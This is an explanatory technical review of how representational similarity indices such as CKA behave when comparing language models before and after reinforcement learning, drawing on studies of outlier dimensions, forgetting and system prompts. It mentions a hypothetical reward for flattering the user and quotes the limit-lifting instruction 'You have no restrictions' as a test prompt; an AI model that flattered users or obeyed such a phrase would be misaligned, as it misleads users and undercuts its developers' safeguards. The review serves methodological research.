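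In language models, a few activation dimensions can dominate a similarity score. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five dimensions accounted for most of the variation in similarity between tokens, and that removing just one often completely changed which tokens looked alike. The model's behaviour depended on these dimensions far less. The paper studied cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, but CKA depends on the same dot products between activations.

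*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) distinguishes outlier dimensions, which are extreme for most inputs, from massive activations, which are extreme only at particular tokens, often the first in the text. In the last layer, outlier dimensions help a model to predict frequent words. Centring removes the part of an outlier dimension that is constant across inputs, so only its variation affects CKA. A massive activation makes a single token's row of the activation matrix extreme, and the row stays extreme after centring.

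Models differ greatly in how much a few directions dominate their activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, and that one or two principal components explain 50% to 90% of the variance in its middle layers. In Llama-3-8B, the largest activations are 30 to 40, and it takes hundreds of components to explain the same share of variance. The three models in Chan and colleagues' main comparison have the same architecture and size as Qwen2.5-1.5B, so their middle-layer CKA may depend on one or two directions. But CKA fell across the supervised step in that comparison, so any such directions did not keep every score high.

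Averaging over tokens does not remove the problem. Suppose the first token of every prompt has a value of 8,000 in one dimension, and the other tokens have ordinary values there. The average in that dimension is then about 160 for a 50-token prompt and about 80 for a 100-token prompt. Prompts would differ mostly because of their length, which is the same for both checkpoints, so CKA would be close to 1 almost whatever training did. This probably didn't happen in the layers where *PRISM* found scores of 0.41 and 0.63, because the prompts were the same before and after mid-training, which would have kept the scores close to 1. It could still have happened in other layers.

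Two common precautions keep a few high-variance dimensions from dominating the score. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA. *All Bark and No Bite* recommends standardising, which divides each dimension by its standard deviation so that all dimensions count equally. Standardised CKA is no longer invariant to rotation, but this matters little when the two models' axes already correspond. A bigger drawback is that standardising also amplifies dimensions that are mostly noise. Computing the score with and without either adjustment, or with and without the first token, would show how much a few dimensions contribute.

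### The same models on different text

A similarity score between two models depends on the inputs used to compute it. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) measured this dependence using 64 vision models and 23 image datasets. The ranking of model pairs by similarity changed from one dataset to another. It was fairly stable among models trained on unlabelled images, and less so among models trained to classify. Scores varied most across datasets for pairs with middling average scores, and varied little for pairs with very high or very low ones.

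If language models behave similarly, a score of 0.999 after RL should stay about the same on other text of the same general kind, but a score of 0.75 may depend on the text as well as on the two models. The gap between maths prompts and tool requests in the first RL run of *The Reasoning Trap* is consistent with this.

Averaging hidden states over tokens can also raise the score. The mean mostly reflects the question's vocabulary, which two checkpoints with nearly the same embeddings will represent similarly whatever else has changed. Comparing only the last tokens avoids this but leaves out the rest of the text. The last token of a question is often a question mark, whose hidden state has to summarise the whole question.

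### What a score should be compared with

A raw score means little without reference points, such as the score for unrelated models. Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models from different developers and model generations on the TruthfulQA questions. Even after debiasing, every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. When they kept the architectures but replaced all the weights with random ones, the average was still 0.46. A random network preserves some of the similarities between texts, so part of any score comes from the inputs and the architecture.

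A score of 0.999 is very high, but RL-trained models start as copies of their base models, and other copies also stay similar through a great deal of training. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this similarity to test whether one model was secretly built from another. It compared Llama-2-7B with six models that developers had made by training it further, on between 5 million and 700 billion tokens. At layer 18, all six scored between 0.995 and 0.999, while unrelated models scored about 0.22. The model trained on 700 billion tokens, a mathematics model called Llemma, still scored 0.996, although its further training was about a third as long as Llama-2's own pretraining.

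A provenance test of this kind works only if further training barely affects CKA, so a high score after RL is weak evidence that RL in particular preserves a model. In *PRISM*, mid-training on about 27 billion tokens lowered CKA to 0.41 in Nemotron-H's lowest layer, while 700 billion tokens in the provenance study left layer 18 of Llama-2-7B almost unchanged. The amount of training evidently doesn't decide the score. The two studies used different models, layers, prompts and ways of combining tokens, any of which could explain the difference.

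Later work suggests that the *REEF* results do not generalise well. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, base and instruct versions scored only 0.843 on average before debiasing, and the scores of related and unrelated pairs overlapped. After debiasing, Qwen3-1.7B was slightly closer to the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruct version (0.674). *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran the *REEF* test on 34 models with standardised activations. Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version scored 0.816, and the test ranked the true source first in 15 of 22 cases.

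Sample size and choice of text also affect these tests. Zhang and colleagues found that scores for unrelated models declined as they added inputs, and levelled off after 200 to 300. The bias formula predicts this, since the floor for 50 effective dimensions falls from 0.83 with 10 inputs to 0.2 with 200. The score gap between descendants and unrelated models was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a set of statements for testing hate speech detection.

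The most useful reference point for an RL study would be a second RL run from the same checkpoint with a different random seed. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) uses a similar baseline for models trained on artificial grammars, comparing every pair of seeds within each training condition. There seems to be no published equivalent for RL on a large language model.

Such a run would show whether a small drop in CKA reflects something that RL does consistently. Suppose two RL models each score 0.9993 against the starting checkpoint. They would score about 0.9986 against each other if the two runs had changed the similarity pattern in unrelated ways, and close to 1 if both had made the same change. Differences this small are measurable, because the *PRISM* scores varied very little between subsets of prompts.

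## How can the score stay near 1 when something important has changed?

Even with plenty of varied text and no dominant inputs, a score can stay near 1 when something important has changed. CKA gives almost no weight to directions along which the activations vary little, and when a change is small, the score falls by much less than the change itself. Both models also usually read the same text, so the comparison leaves out any difference in what they would write.

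### Small directions and large weights

As the four-prompt example showed, linear CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, so a direction with 1% of the main one's variance gets about 0.01% of its weight.

CKA uses only the activations, but how much a direction matters to the model also depends on the weights that later layers apply to it. Suppose the main coordinate has a standard deviation of 10, a minor one has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. If a unit in the next layer gives the main coordinate a weight of 1 and the minor one a weight of 10, each contributes half the variance of the unit's input. Erasing the minor coordinate removes that half but lowers CKA by only 0.005%. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, makes such large weights less likely but does not rule them out.

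CKA does fall when a low-variance direction becomes a high-variance one. If training in the four-prompt example had raised the second coordinate from ±1 to ±10 instead of erasing it, the score would have dropped to 0.71. The changes that CKA misses in this way are in directions that have little variance in both models. If RL added a new ability that accounted for much of the variance in the activations, the score would fall, but it might not fall if RL only changed how the model uses a low-variance direction it already had.

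### Why small changes barely lower the score

CKA responds weakly to small changes even in the large directions. Shi, Han and colleagues work this out in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), treating CKA as a comparison of the distances between inputs in the two models. They split the difference between the models into two parts. One is a rule that stretches or compresses the distances without changing their order. The other is a residual, a random error in each distance that the rule does not explain. If the rule changes nothing, CKA for a large number of inputs is approximately

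$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\varsigma^2}} \approx 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\varsigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the residual and $\varsigma$ measures how much the distances themselves vary (the result uses squared distances throughout).

| Residual as a share of the spread of distances | CKA |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99995 |
| 5% | 0.9988 |
| 10% | 0.995 |
| 30% | 0.958 |
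| 50% | 0.894 |

CKA is a cosine, which is almost flat near its maximum, so its drop below 1 shrinks with the square of the change. Halving the residual cuts the drop to a quarter.

The formula assumes that the errors in different distances are independent, but in a real model they are not, because moving one input's hidden state changes its distance to every other input. Two other results don't need this assumption. *AttnDiff* (2026), which presents a method for tracing which model another was built from, proves that $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ is at most $2\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the relative change in the centred similarity matrix. A 5% change in that matrix can therefore lower the score by at most 0.005, whatever form the change takes. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) gives a similar bound in terms of the activations themselves. When the activations change from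 $X$ to $X+E$, the terms proportional to $E$ appear equally in the numerator and denominator of CKA and cancel, so the first terms left are proportional to the square of $E$.

The four-prompt example shows both effects. The erased coordinate had 1% as much variance as the other, so erasing it changed the similarity matrix by 1%, and the cosine reduced that to a 0.005% drop in the score. The cosine's flattening matters less, because converting the score back to an angle, as with Nemotron-H's 2.1 degrees, undoes it. No conversion recovers the part of the change that lay in directions with almost no weight.

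Shi and colleagues also explain how CKA can stay high while many nearest neighbours change, as Chan and colleagues found after RL. How much the residual lowers CKA depends on its size relative to the overall spread of distances. Its effect on k-NN overlap depends on how many inputs it moves into or out of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours. The distances to inputs just inside and just outside that set may differ by much less than the overall spread, so a residual too small to affect CKA much can replace many neighbours.

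Conversely, CKA can be low even when two models rank all the distances identically and so have identical neighbours. This can happen when one model compresses large distances more than the other.

### How much can researchers delete before the score drops?

Ding and colleagues tested the indices against known losses of information. They checked whether each index was sensitive, meaning it changed when something that affects a model's function changed, and whether it was specific, meaning it stayed the same when nothing important had changed. Most of their language experiments used BERT, a 2018 model that processes text but doesn't generate answers as today's chatbots do.

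One sensitivity test deleted principal components from BERT's hidden states, starting with the smallest. A linear probe that classified film-review sentences as positive or negative measured how much useful information remained. An index counted as detecting the deletion once the distance between the original and reduced states exceeded the typical distance between two BERT models pretrained from different random seeds. The results below are for the last layer, where the probe started at 80% accuracy and guessing gives 50%.

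| Index | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) averages the canonical correlations like ordinary CCA but gives more weight to those that account for more of the original activations.

A simple calculation shows why CKA needed so much deletion. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along the principal directions, the CKA between a representation and its truncated copy is

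$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}}$$

The equivalent cosine for Procrustes has the same formula as CKA, except that the variances are not squared. If the variances of the 768 directions in a BERT layer fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, keeping only the 23 largest directions (3%) would give a CKA of 0.987 with the original layer and a Procrustes cosine of 0.72.

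The percentages in the table depend on the threshold. A base model and its RL-trained version are closer together than two BERT models trained from different seeds, so a study of RL could use a much stricter threshold, and CKA would then detect a deletion sooner. But CKA would still give the small components less weight than Procrustes does.

PWCCA detected losses early but had poor specificity. Ding and colleagues compared layer 7 in two BERT models that differed only in their random seed. PWCCA measured a larger distance between the two versions of layer 7 than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. CKA distinguished layer 7 of the other model from layers 4 and 10, and Procrustes distinguished layers once they were four or five apart. As with the layer-matching tests, this failure matters less in studies of RL, because both models come from the same checkpoint.

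### Which index follows accuracy best?

Ding and colleagues also ran a broader test in which they collected many representations, took the one with the best accuracy on some task as the reference, and checked whether representations further from it differed more in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlation between distance and accuracy difference, where 1 means the two rank in the same order and 0 means no relation.

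| What varied between the BERT models | Accuracy measured | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and components deleted | Sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym test | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
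| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical test | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

CKA did best when the representations came from different layers, which differ in large and obvious ways. It fell behind when the representations differed in small components.

The third row is the closest to an RL comparison because all its models descended from one checkpoint. They were 100 copies of a pretrained BERT, each fine-tuned with a different seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their accuracy was about equal on ordinary sentence pairs, but it ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs that share words without one following from the other. All three indices, computed only on ordinary sentences, partly predicted which models would fail on those pairs. CKA was the weakest predictor, and the differences were statistically significant at most layers.

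No index was much use on the antonym and numerical tests. Nor was any much use for the 100 small image classifiers that Ding and colleagues tested on corrupted photographs, where the correlations were 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. Procrustes was the most consistent index overall, but its average correlation on the language tests was only slightly higher than CKA's (0.58 versus 0.56). Ding and colleagues did not test SVCCA.

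### Moving the score without changing the function

CKA can also fall when little of importance has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues studied this in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), mostly using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They began with a theorem. Take a representation $X$, leave a share $\rho$ of the inputs where they are (at most half), and shift all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

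$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of the unmoved inputs}\|^2}{\text{mean squared length of all inputs}}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

where $D$ is the effective number of dimensions. If a tenth of the inputs stay put, the first factor is 0.11. The limit is usually low, although the inputs within each group have kept their arrangement exactly.

Such a shift does not affect a later layer whose weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift. In one experiment, Davari and colleagues took the hidden states of 10,000 images at the last layer before a classifier's output and moved a subset of them without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell quickly to near 0, even though the same linear classifier labelled more than 90% of the images correctly before and after the move.

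They then trained a network to change the CKA scores between pairs of its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. Researchers use heatmaps of these scores to describe how a network is organised.

| Version of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.9% |
| CKA between first and last layers pushed up | 85.4% |
| CKA between all layers pushed up | 85.5% |
| CKA between all layers pushed down | 85.4% |

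They even made the heatmap look like a Christmas tree and a carrot while accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. They found that the network had raised its scores by shifting part of a single class away from the rest, much as the theorem describes.

Irrelevant noise can have a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong noise to one of two otherwise identical representations limits their CKA to roughly $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the clean representation and $P$ is the number of inputs. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.1.

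These are mainly failures of specificity, so they matter most for interpreting low scores. For example, Nemotron-H's score of 0.41 after mid-training may overstate how much of the model's computation changed. The failures are less relevant to the high scores after RL, because GRPO does not train a model to keep its CKA high, and Davari and colleagues note that some of the shifts they studied may be rare in practice.

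They also compared a network trained normally, one trained to memorise random labels, and one with untrained random weights. CKA between the early layers of the normal network and those of the other two was fairly high, yet the filters in those layers looked completely different and were not equally useful for classification. Chan and colleagues cite this work and a 2024 study by Hayne and colleagues as reasons not to treat CKA as a direct proxy for a model's function.

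### A test on recent language models

Usama and Chang's study comes closest to testing these worries on modern language models. They compared each of 17 instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with itself by running 100 questions with and without a system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the user's message). The 20 system prompts included personas, formatting rules, safety instructions and near-empty instructions. They counted a layer as affected if CKA fell below 0.95.

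In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts affected about 50% of layers on average, safety prompts 7%, and near-empty prompts 5%. Usama and Chang also trained a probe to identify the type of system prompt from the difference between the hidden states with and without it. The probe's accuracy was at least 85% at every layer and averaged 98%, compared with 21% by chance. CKA ranged from 0.88 to 1.0 across the same layers. A difference that hardly lowers CKA can therefore be enough to identify the type of system prompt.

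Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without reorganising their computation. That may be right, since a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. But their CKA threshold of 0.95 is lenient. At that score, the two models' similarity patterns are 18 degrees apart, so the part that changed could be a third as large as the part that stayed the same, and the layer would still count as unaffected.

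They also found that the instruction "You have no restrictions" produced almost the same curve of CKA against depth as the safety prompts did (correlation 0.997), and they take this to mean that the two kinds of instruction use the same internal pathways. However, each curve shows only how far the activations moved from the no-prompt baseline at each layer, so two instructions that pushed the hidden states equally far in opposite directions would produce the same curve. Similarly, two RL runs that rewarded opposite behaviours could both score 0.999 against their starting checkpoint.

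Large drops in CKA do tend to mark layers that matter. Across the 17 models, those in which system prompts affected more layers also varied their answers more from prompt to prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Usama and Chang then replaced the activations at the five most affected layers with those from a run without the system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the output more than the same replacement at the five least affected layers. But they measured how much of the answer to a coding question looked like code, which would not reveal a change in what the model refuses to do.

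CKA and Procrustes also had a correlation of 0.99 in this study. Ding and colleagues found that the two measures diverged when they deleted small components, but this difference may matter little for broad changes such as those a persona prompt causes. It is an open question whether RL is more like a persona prompt or more like the deletion of small components.

Testing whether a similarity index detects important changes would take models whose differences researchers already know. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity indices, describes two ways to do this. One is to check whether an index tracks the differences between two models' predictions. The other is to build groups of models that are alike within each group and different between groups, and check whether the index tells the groups apart. For RL, the second approach could mean training several models from one checkpoint with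 a reward for correct maths and several more with a reward for, say, flattering the user. An index suited to detecting changes in behaviour should rate models from the same group as more alike than models from different groups.

### What a high CKA does establish

The best defence of CKA is that it measures something useful about a model's representations as a whole. Chan and colleagues point to a 2025 result by Harvey and colleagues, who showed that linear CKA gives the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two models over a family of tasks. A version of the argument takes three steps:

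1. Define a task as a list $z$ of target values, one for each input. The targets might be 1 for prompts that contain an error and −1 for the rest.
2. For each model, choose the readout weights $w$ that make the outputs $Xw$ follow $z$ as strongly as possible, with a penalty for large weights. Maximising $z^\top Xw - \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$ gives $w = X^\top z$. The outputs are then $XX^\top z = Kz$ for one model and $Lz$ for the other, where $K$ and $L$ are the similarity matrices that CKA compares.
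3. Measure agreement by the dot product of the two lists of outputs, and average it over random tasks whose targets are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The average is $\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}$, the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the typical sizes of the two lists gives CKA itself.

A CKA of 0.9993 therefore means that simple readouts of the two models give nearly the same outputs, on average over all possible ways of labelling these inputs. A model whose representations had broadly degraded could not score this high.

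However, an average can stay high when one task is lost. In the four-prompt example, the readout for "contains an error" gives outputs of 4 times the targets before training and 0 after, so the models' agreement on that task is 0. The readout for "code or prose" gives 400 times the targets in both models. This second task contributes 160,000 to the average, while the first would have contributed only 16 if training had left it unchanged. The weights in step 2 cause this imbalance. A direction with little variance produces small activations and also receives a small readout weight, so its output is proportional to its variance, and multiplying the two models' outputs squares that variance.

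If an ordinary least-squares fit replaces the penalised readout, the average becomes the sum of the squared canonical correlations, which counts every direction equally. CKA and CCA can thus be used to answer the same question under different assumptions about how the activations are read. The later layers of a language model match neither assumption exactly. Their weights come from a long training run and need not be small where the activations are small.

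Equal weighting would not remove the problem either. If the average covered a thousand independent, equally weighted tasks and RL completely destroyed one of them, CKA would still be about 0.9995. The lowest score after RL in *PRISM* was 0.9993. High scores are therefore good evidence against broad damage to what the model represents, but weak evidence about any particular ability. RL often has a narrow target, such as solving a certain type of problem in a format that a checker can read, so its effects may be the kind that CKA detects poorly.

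The average also runs over the inputs, so the score can stay high if the test inputs don't include those on which the networks differ. *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a study of making image classifiers forget a class, compared a network trained on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 with another trained on only nine of them. On the missing class, the first network's accuracy was 95% and the second's was 0. CKA between the two networks was 0.26 on images from that class and 0.97 on images from the other nine.

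The two scores aren't quite comparable. Images from nine classes differ from one another in large, stable ways that both networks represent, while images from a single class differ only in detail, so a single class might score fairly low even if neither network had forgotten it. Still, if RL changes how a model handles a particular kind of prompt, the comparison has to include prompts of that kind.

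Le and colleagues also made a network forget a class without changing its internal layers, by removing one direction from the activations just before the final classifier. Accuracy on that class fell from 95% to 0%, while accuracy on the others stayed at about 95%. CKA at every layer before that point would be exactly 1. In a language model, the equivalent is a change to the weights that turn the last hidden state into token probabilities, which no comparison of hidden states can detect.

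### Both models read the same text

Fixing the text in advance, as *PRISM* and Chan and colleagues did, keeps the rows of the two matrices matched. But it leaves out the choice of the next token, which is the main thing RL trains.

At the last layer, a model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the hidden state with that token's vector, then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose RL adds the same small vector to every final hidden state, which raises the score of "Wait" by 1 relative to the alternatives. Reasoning models often write "Wait" before rechecking a step. Where the starting checkpoint would have written it 10% of the time, the trained model writes it 23% of the time, so over ten such points the expected number of rechecks rises from 1 to 2.3. Where the word's probability was one in a million, it remains extremely unlikely.

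Suppose reinforcement learning adds the same vector to every final hidden state. CKA between the base and trained models' hidden states is then exactly 1, because centring removes the shift, but the shift can still change the logits, ignoring the normalisation that most models apply before computing them. Something close to this may happen in practice. Du and colleagues reproduced most of the effect of a short GRPO run by adding a few feature directions to the starting checkpoint's activations.

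When a model generates its own text, small shifts of this kind build up, as in the earlier example where a one-in-a-thousand change per token altered most long answers. They don't build up when both models process the same fixed text, because the next token always comes from that text, whatever the model would have generated. Each position therefore shows only the difference in how the two models process the same tokens up to that point.

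Fixed text is still the right control for testing whether a model represents a given passage in the same way after RL. But Chan and colleagues conclude both that RLVR leaves the model's semantic landscape in place and that it improves the paths the model takes through it. Comparisons on fixed text can support the first claim but cannot test the second, because the text determines the path in advance. Usama and Chang acknowledge a similar limit in their study, which covers a single pass over the prompt and question but not the writing of the answer.

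A fuller comparison would have each model write its own solutions, then run both models on both sets. The scores on the trained model's text would cover the situations that RL leads the model into. Another option is to average each model's hidden states over its own answer to a prompt, giving one row per prompt, so that the rows correspond even though the texts differ. But a model also writes different texts when it answers the same prompt twice, so a drop in this score would be meaningful only if it were larger than the drop between two sets of answers from the starting checkpoint.

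## Do changes in representation scores track changes in behaviour?

If a similarity score tracked behaviour, models with lower scores would behave more differently from their starting checkpoints. Testing this requires many trained models whose behaviour has shifted by different amounts, and no published study appears to have done so for RL-trained language models with CKA, SVCCA or Procrustes. The *PRISM* pass rates cover only six training steps, and Ding and colleagues worked mostly with BERT. The closest evidence comes from research on forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task.

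### Forgetting after RL and after supervised training

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions or tool use, with SFT for some models and GRPO for others. They used the same prompts for both methods and left out GRPO's usual penalty on output drift. They ran each method many times with different settings so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They tested the models' older abilities on six benchmarks of general knowledge, instruction-following, coding and similar skills.

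As they improved on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all their accuracy on earlier tasks, but the SFT models' accuracy on those tasks fell. The fall was steepest in maths, where even small gains on the new task came with a sharp drop.

Benchmark scores can fall just because a model has learned a new answer format, so Shenfeld and colleagues also compared hidden states. They ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through the starting checkpoint and through RL and SFT models with similar accuracy on the new task. The RL model's similarity to the starting checkpoint was the 0.94 mentioned earlier, and the SFT model's was 0.56.

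The index behind these figures is CKNNA, which changes the sum in the numerator of CKA to

$$\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}$$

Here $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ are the centred similarity matrices. The mask $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 if inputs $i$ and $j$ are among each other's nearest neighbours in both models, and 0 otherwise. The two sums in the denominator use the same mask. Under the definition in *RL's Razor*, a pair of inputs that were neighbours before training but not after drops out of all three sums, so the score does not directly count lost neighbours. The scores are also not comparable with the plain CKA scores in *PRISM*.

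The lower score went with more forgetting, as expected if the index tracks behaviour. But SFT could have lowered the score and caused the forgetting through separate effects. With only two training methods, the comparison also can't show whether a model scoring 0.80 would forget an intermediate amount.

### Which measurements predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues used a three-layer network small enough to train hundreds of times, so they could compare measurements across many runs. They pretrained it on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. For a digit, the network had to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers to a picture of a 4. They then trained it further on the digits alone, using several versions of SFT and GRPO, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

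The measurement that predicted this loss best was forward KL on the new task, averaged over inputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability the starting checkpoint gives output $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the trained model's. The value is large when the trained model has become unlikely to produce outputs that the starting checkpoint favoured. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic function of each measurement accounts for.

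| Measurement | $R^2$ with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL (the two models swapped) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Activation change, two kinds of distance | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Weight change, three kinds of distance | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Activation change predicted forgetting about as well as weight change did, and much less well than KL. *RL's Razor* attributes this to each training method producing its own curve, so an SFT model and an RL model could have drifted equally far in activation space and forgotten different amounts. Comparisons such as Chan and colleagues', which set the similarity scores of an SFT pair beside those of an RL pair, therefore need caution, because a given drop in the score may not mean the same thing for both methods.

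This test measured activation change as the raw distance between hidden states. It did not include CKA or Procrustes, and either could do better or worse. Forward KL also has an advantage because it measures behaviour. It uses the change in a model's outputs on one task to predict the change in its outputs on another, whereas activation measurements use changes inside the network to predict changes in outputs.

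In the language models, the fit between KL and forgetting was weaker, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors of the fit average zero. But the errors of a least-squares fit with a constant term always average zero, so this doesn't support their explanation. They report no matching figure for activation change in language models, so they compare the two kinds of measurement directly only in the small network.

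*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a looser relationship when it compared SFT with GRPO on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to eight billion parameters. The models trained with RL again forgot less, but the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. KL is probably a better guide to forgetting than activation distance, but it tracks forgetting less closely in language models than it did in the small network.

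### Why learning from its own attempts keeps a model's outputs close

A model rarely generates answers to which it assigns very low probability. RL trains on the model's own answers, so it seldom makes these unlikely answers more probable, whereas SFT does so whenever they appear in its training data.

The digit task makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the starting network gives a probability of 0.16 to each of the five even labels and 0.04 to each odd one. It is right 80% of the time. Suppose it samples labels repeatedly and keeps only the correct ones. The kept labels follow a new distribution, with 0.2 on each even label. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL from the starting network:

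$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$$

One of their SFT versions instead trained the network to answer "0" for every even digit. This policy is also always correct, but its KL from the starting network is $-\ln 0.16 \approx 1.83$, about eight times as large, because the network has to stop giving four other correct labels.

Each step of RL moves the model a little towards the filtered version of its own current outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues show that, with right-or-wrong rewards and under certain mathematical conditions, repeating this step leads to the always-correct model closest to the starting one. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet those conditions. Their proof also concerns reverse KL, but forward KL predicted forgetting slightly better.

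Three experiments support the explanation. One compared four methods on the chemistry questions: two that learn from the model's own attempts and two that learn from answers written in advance. One method of each type also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own attempts stayed closer to the starting model in KL divergence and forgot less, so learning from wrong answers did not cause the difference.

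The small network forgot even less when trained with SFT on labels drawn from the closest always-correct distribution than when trained with RL. When trained with SFT on labels from an RL-trained network, it matched that network on both tasks. How much it forgot therefore depended on the output distribution it learned, not on whether it was trained with SFT or RL.

One result from Chen and colleagues is hard to fit into this account. They had the starting checkpoint write answers and used the correct ones for SFT. According to the proof, those answers come from the closest always-correct distribution, so learning them should have caused little forgetting. Yet the resulting model forgot much more than the RL model at a similar gain on the new task. Generating fresh answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced the forgetting.

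This is probably because a language model can word a correct answer in very many ways. SFT on a few samples makes those exact texts much more probable, which moves the model away from the distribution they came from. The small network has ten possible outputs, so a modest number of samples represents the whole distribution fairly well.

This account covers output probabilities and doesn't directly describe hidden states. RL could keep the outputs close to the base model's on most inputs while changing how the model produces them.

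Shenfeld and colleagues also examined the claim that RL changes only a small share of a model's weights while SFT changes nearly all of them. They traced the pattern to bfloat16, a number format with only about eight binary digits of precision, in which neighbouring values differ by roughly 0.4% to 0.8%. An update much smaller than that rounds back to the old value, and RL's updates are often that small. When they repeated the training in the more precise float32 format, the models performed identically and the pattern disappeared. A count of unchanged weights is therefore weak evidence that RL leaves most of a model alone.

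### Similar activations, different answers

*Convergence Without Understanding*, also by Usama and Chang, examines whether models with similar hidden states give similar answers. The main results cover 14 instruction-tuned models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 800 problems, 200 each from GSM8K (maths), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA and HellaSwag (commonsense). Usama and Chang recorded each model's hidden state at the last token of each problem. For each of the 91 pairs of models, they computed CKA on subsets of the problems chosen by how the two models answered.

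| Problems in the subset | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Both models gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| The models gave different answers | 0.951 |
| Both correct | 0.897 |
| One correct, one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both wrong | 0.959 |

In 83 of the 91 pairs of models, CKA was higher on the problems where the two models disagreed. Across all 14 models, CKA was also higher on hard problems (solved by at most four models) than on easy ones (solved by at least ten), at 0.897 against 0.830. Maths was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

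Some of this may come from how the subsets mix problems. The figures broken down by answer combine all four benchmarks. Any model represents a maths word problem and a commonsense completion very differently, so the gaps between benchmarks probably dominate the similarity matrices. A subset that mixes the benchmarks more evenly would then score higher, regardless of how the models process the problems. The subsets also differ in size, and plain CKA gives smaller subsets higher scores.

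Usama and Chang also report that similarity drops sharply once a model has settled on an answer. They split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The 0.274 is hard to reconcile with the 0.917 they report for deep layers elsewhere in the paper. All the hidden states come from the last token of the problem, so these figures don't measure similarity while the model is writing its answer.

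Their comparison with random networks also conflicts with Tang and colleagues' finding that trained models are more similar to one another than untrained models are. Their untrained models scored 0.864 with one another, and their trained models scored 0.612.

A probe fitted to predict one model's correctness also predicted another's with 66% accuracy, about three points better than always guessing the more common outcome. As a causal test, Usama and Chang removed the directions that the probe relied on from the hidden states. This changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. The models therefore share some information about whether they will be right, but it has little effect on which answers they choose.

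These results show that a high CKA between separately trained models is poor evidence that they will answer alike. This finding doesn't carry over directly to a base model and its RL-trained version. Separately trained models share only their general architecture and the broad kind of text they learned from, so their representations are similar mostly in how they encode the input. An RL-trained model starts from its base model's weights, and CKA between the two can still be almost 1 on every kind of problem after training. A more useful test for such a pair is whether the small drop in CKA is larger on the problems whose answers RL changed.

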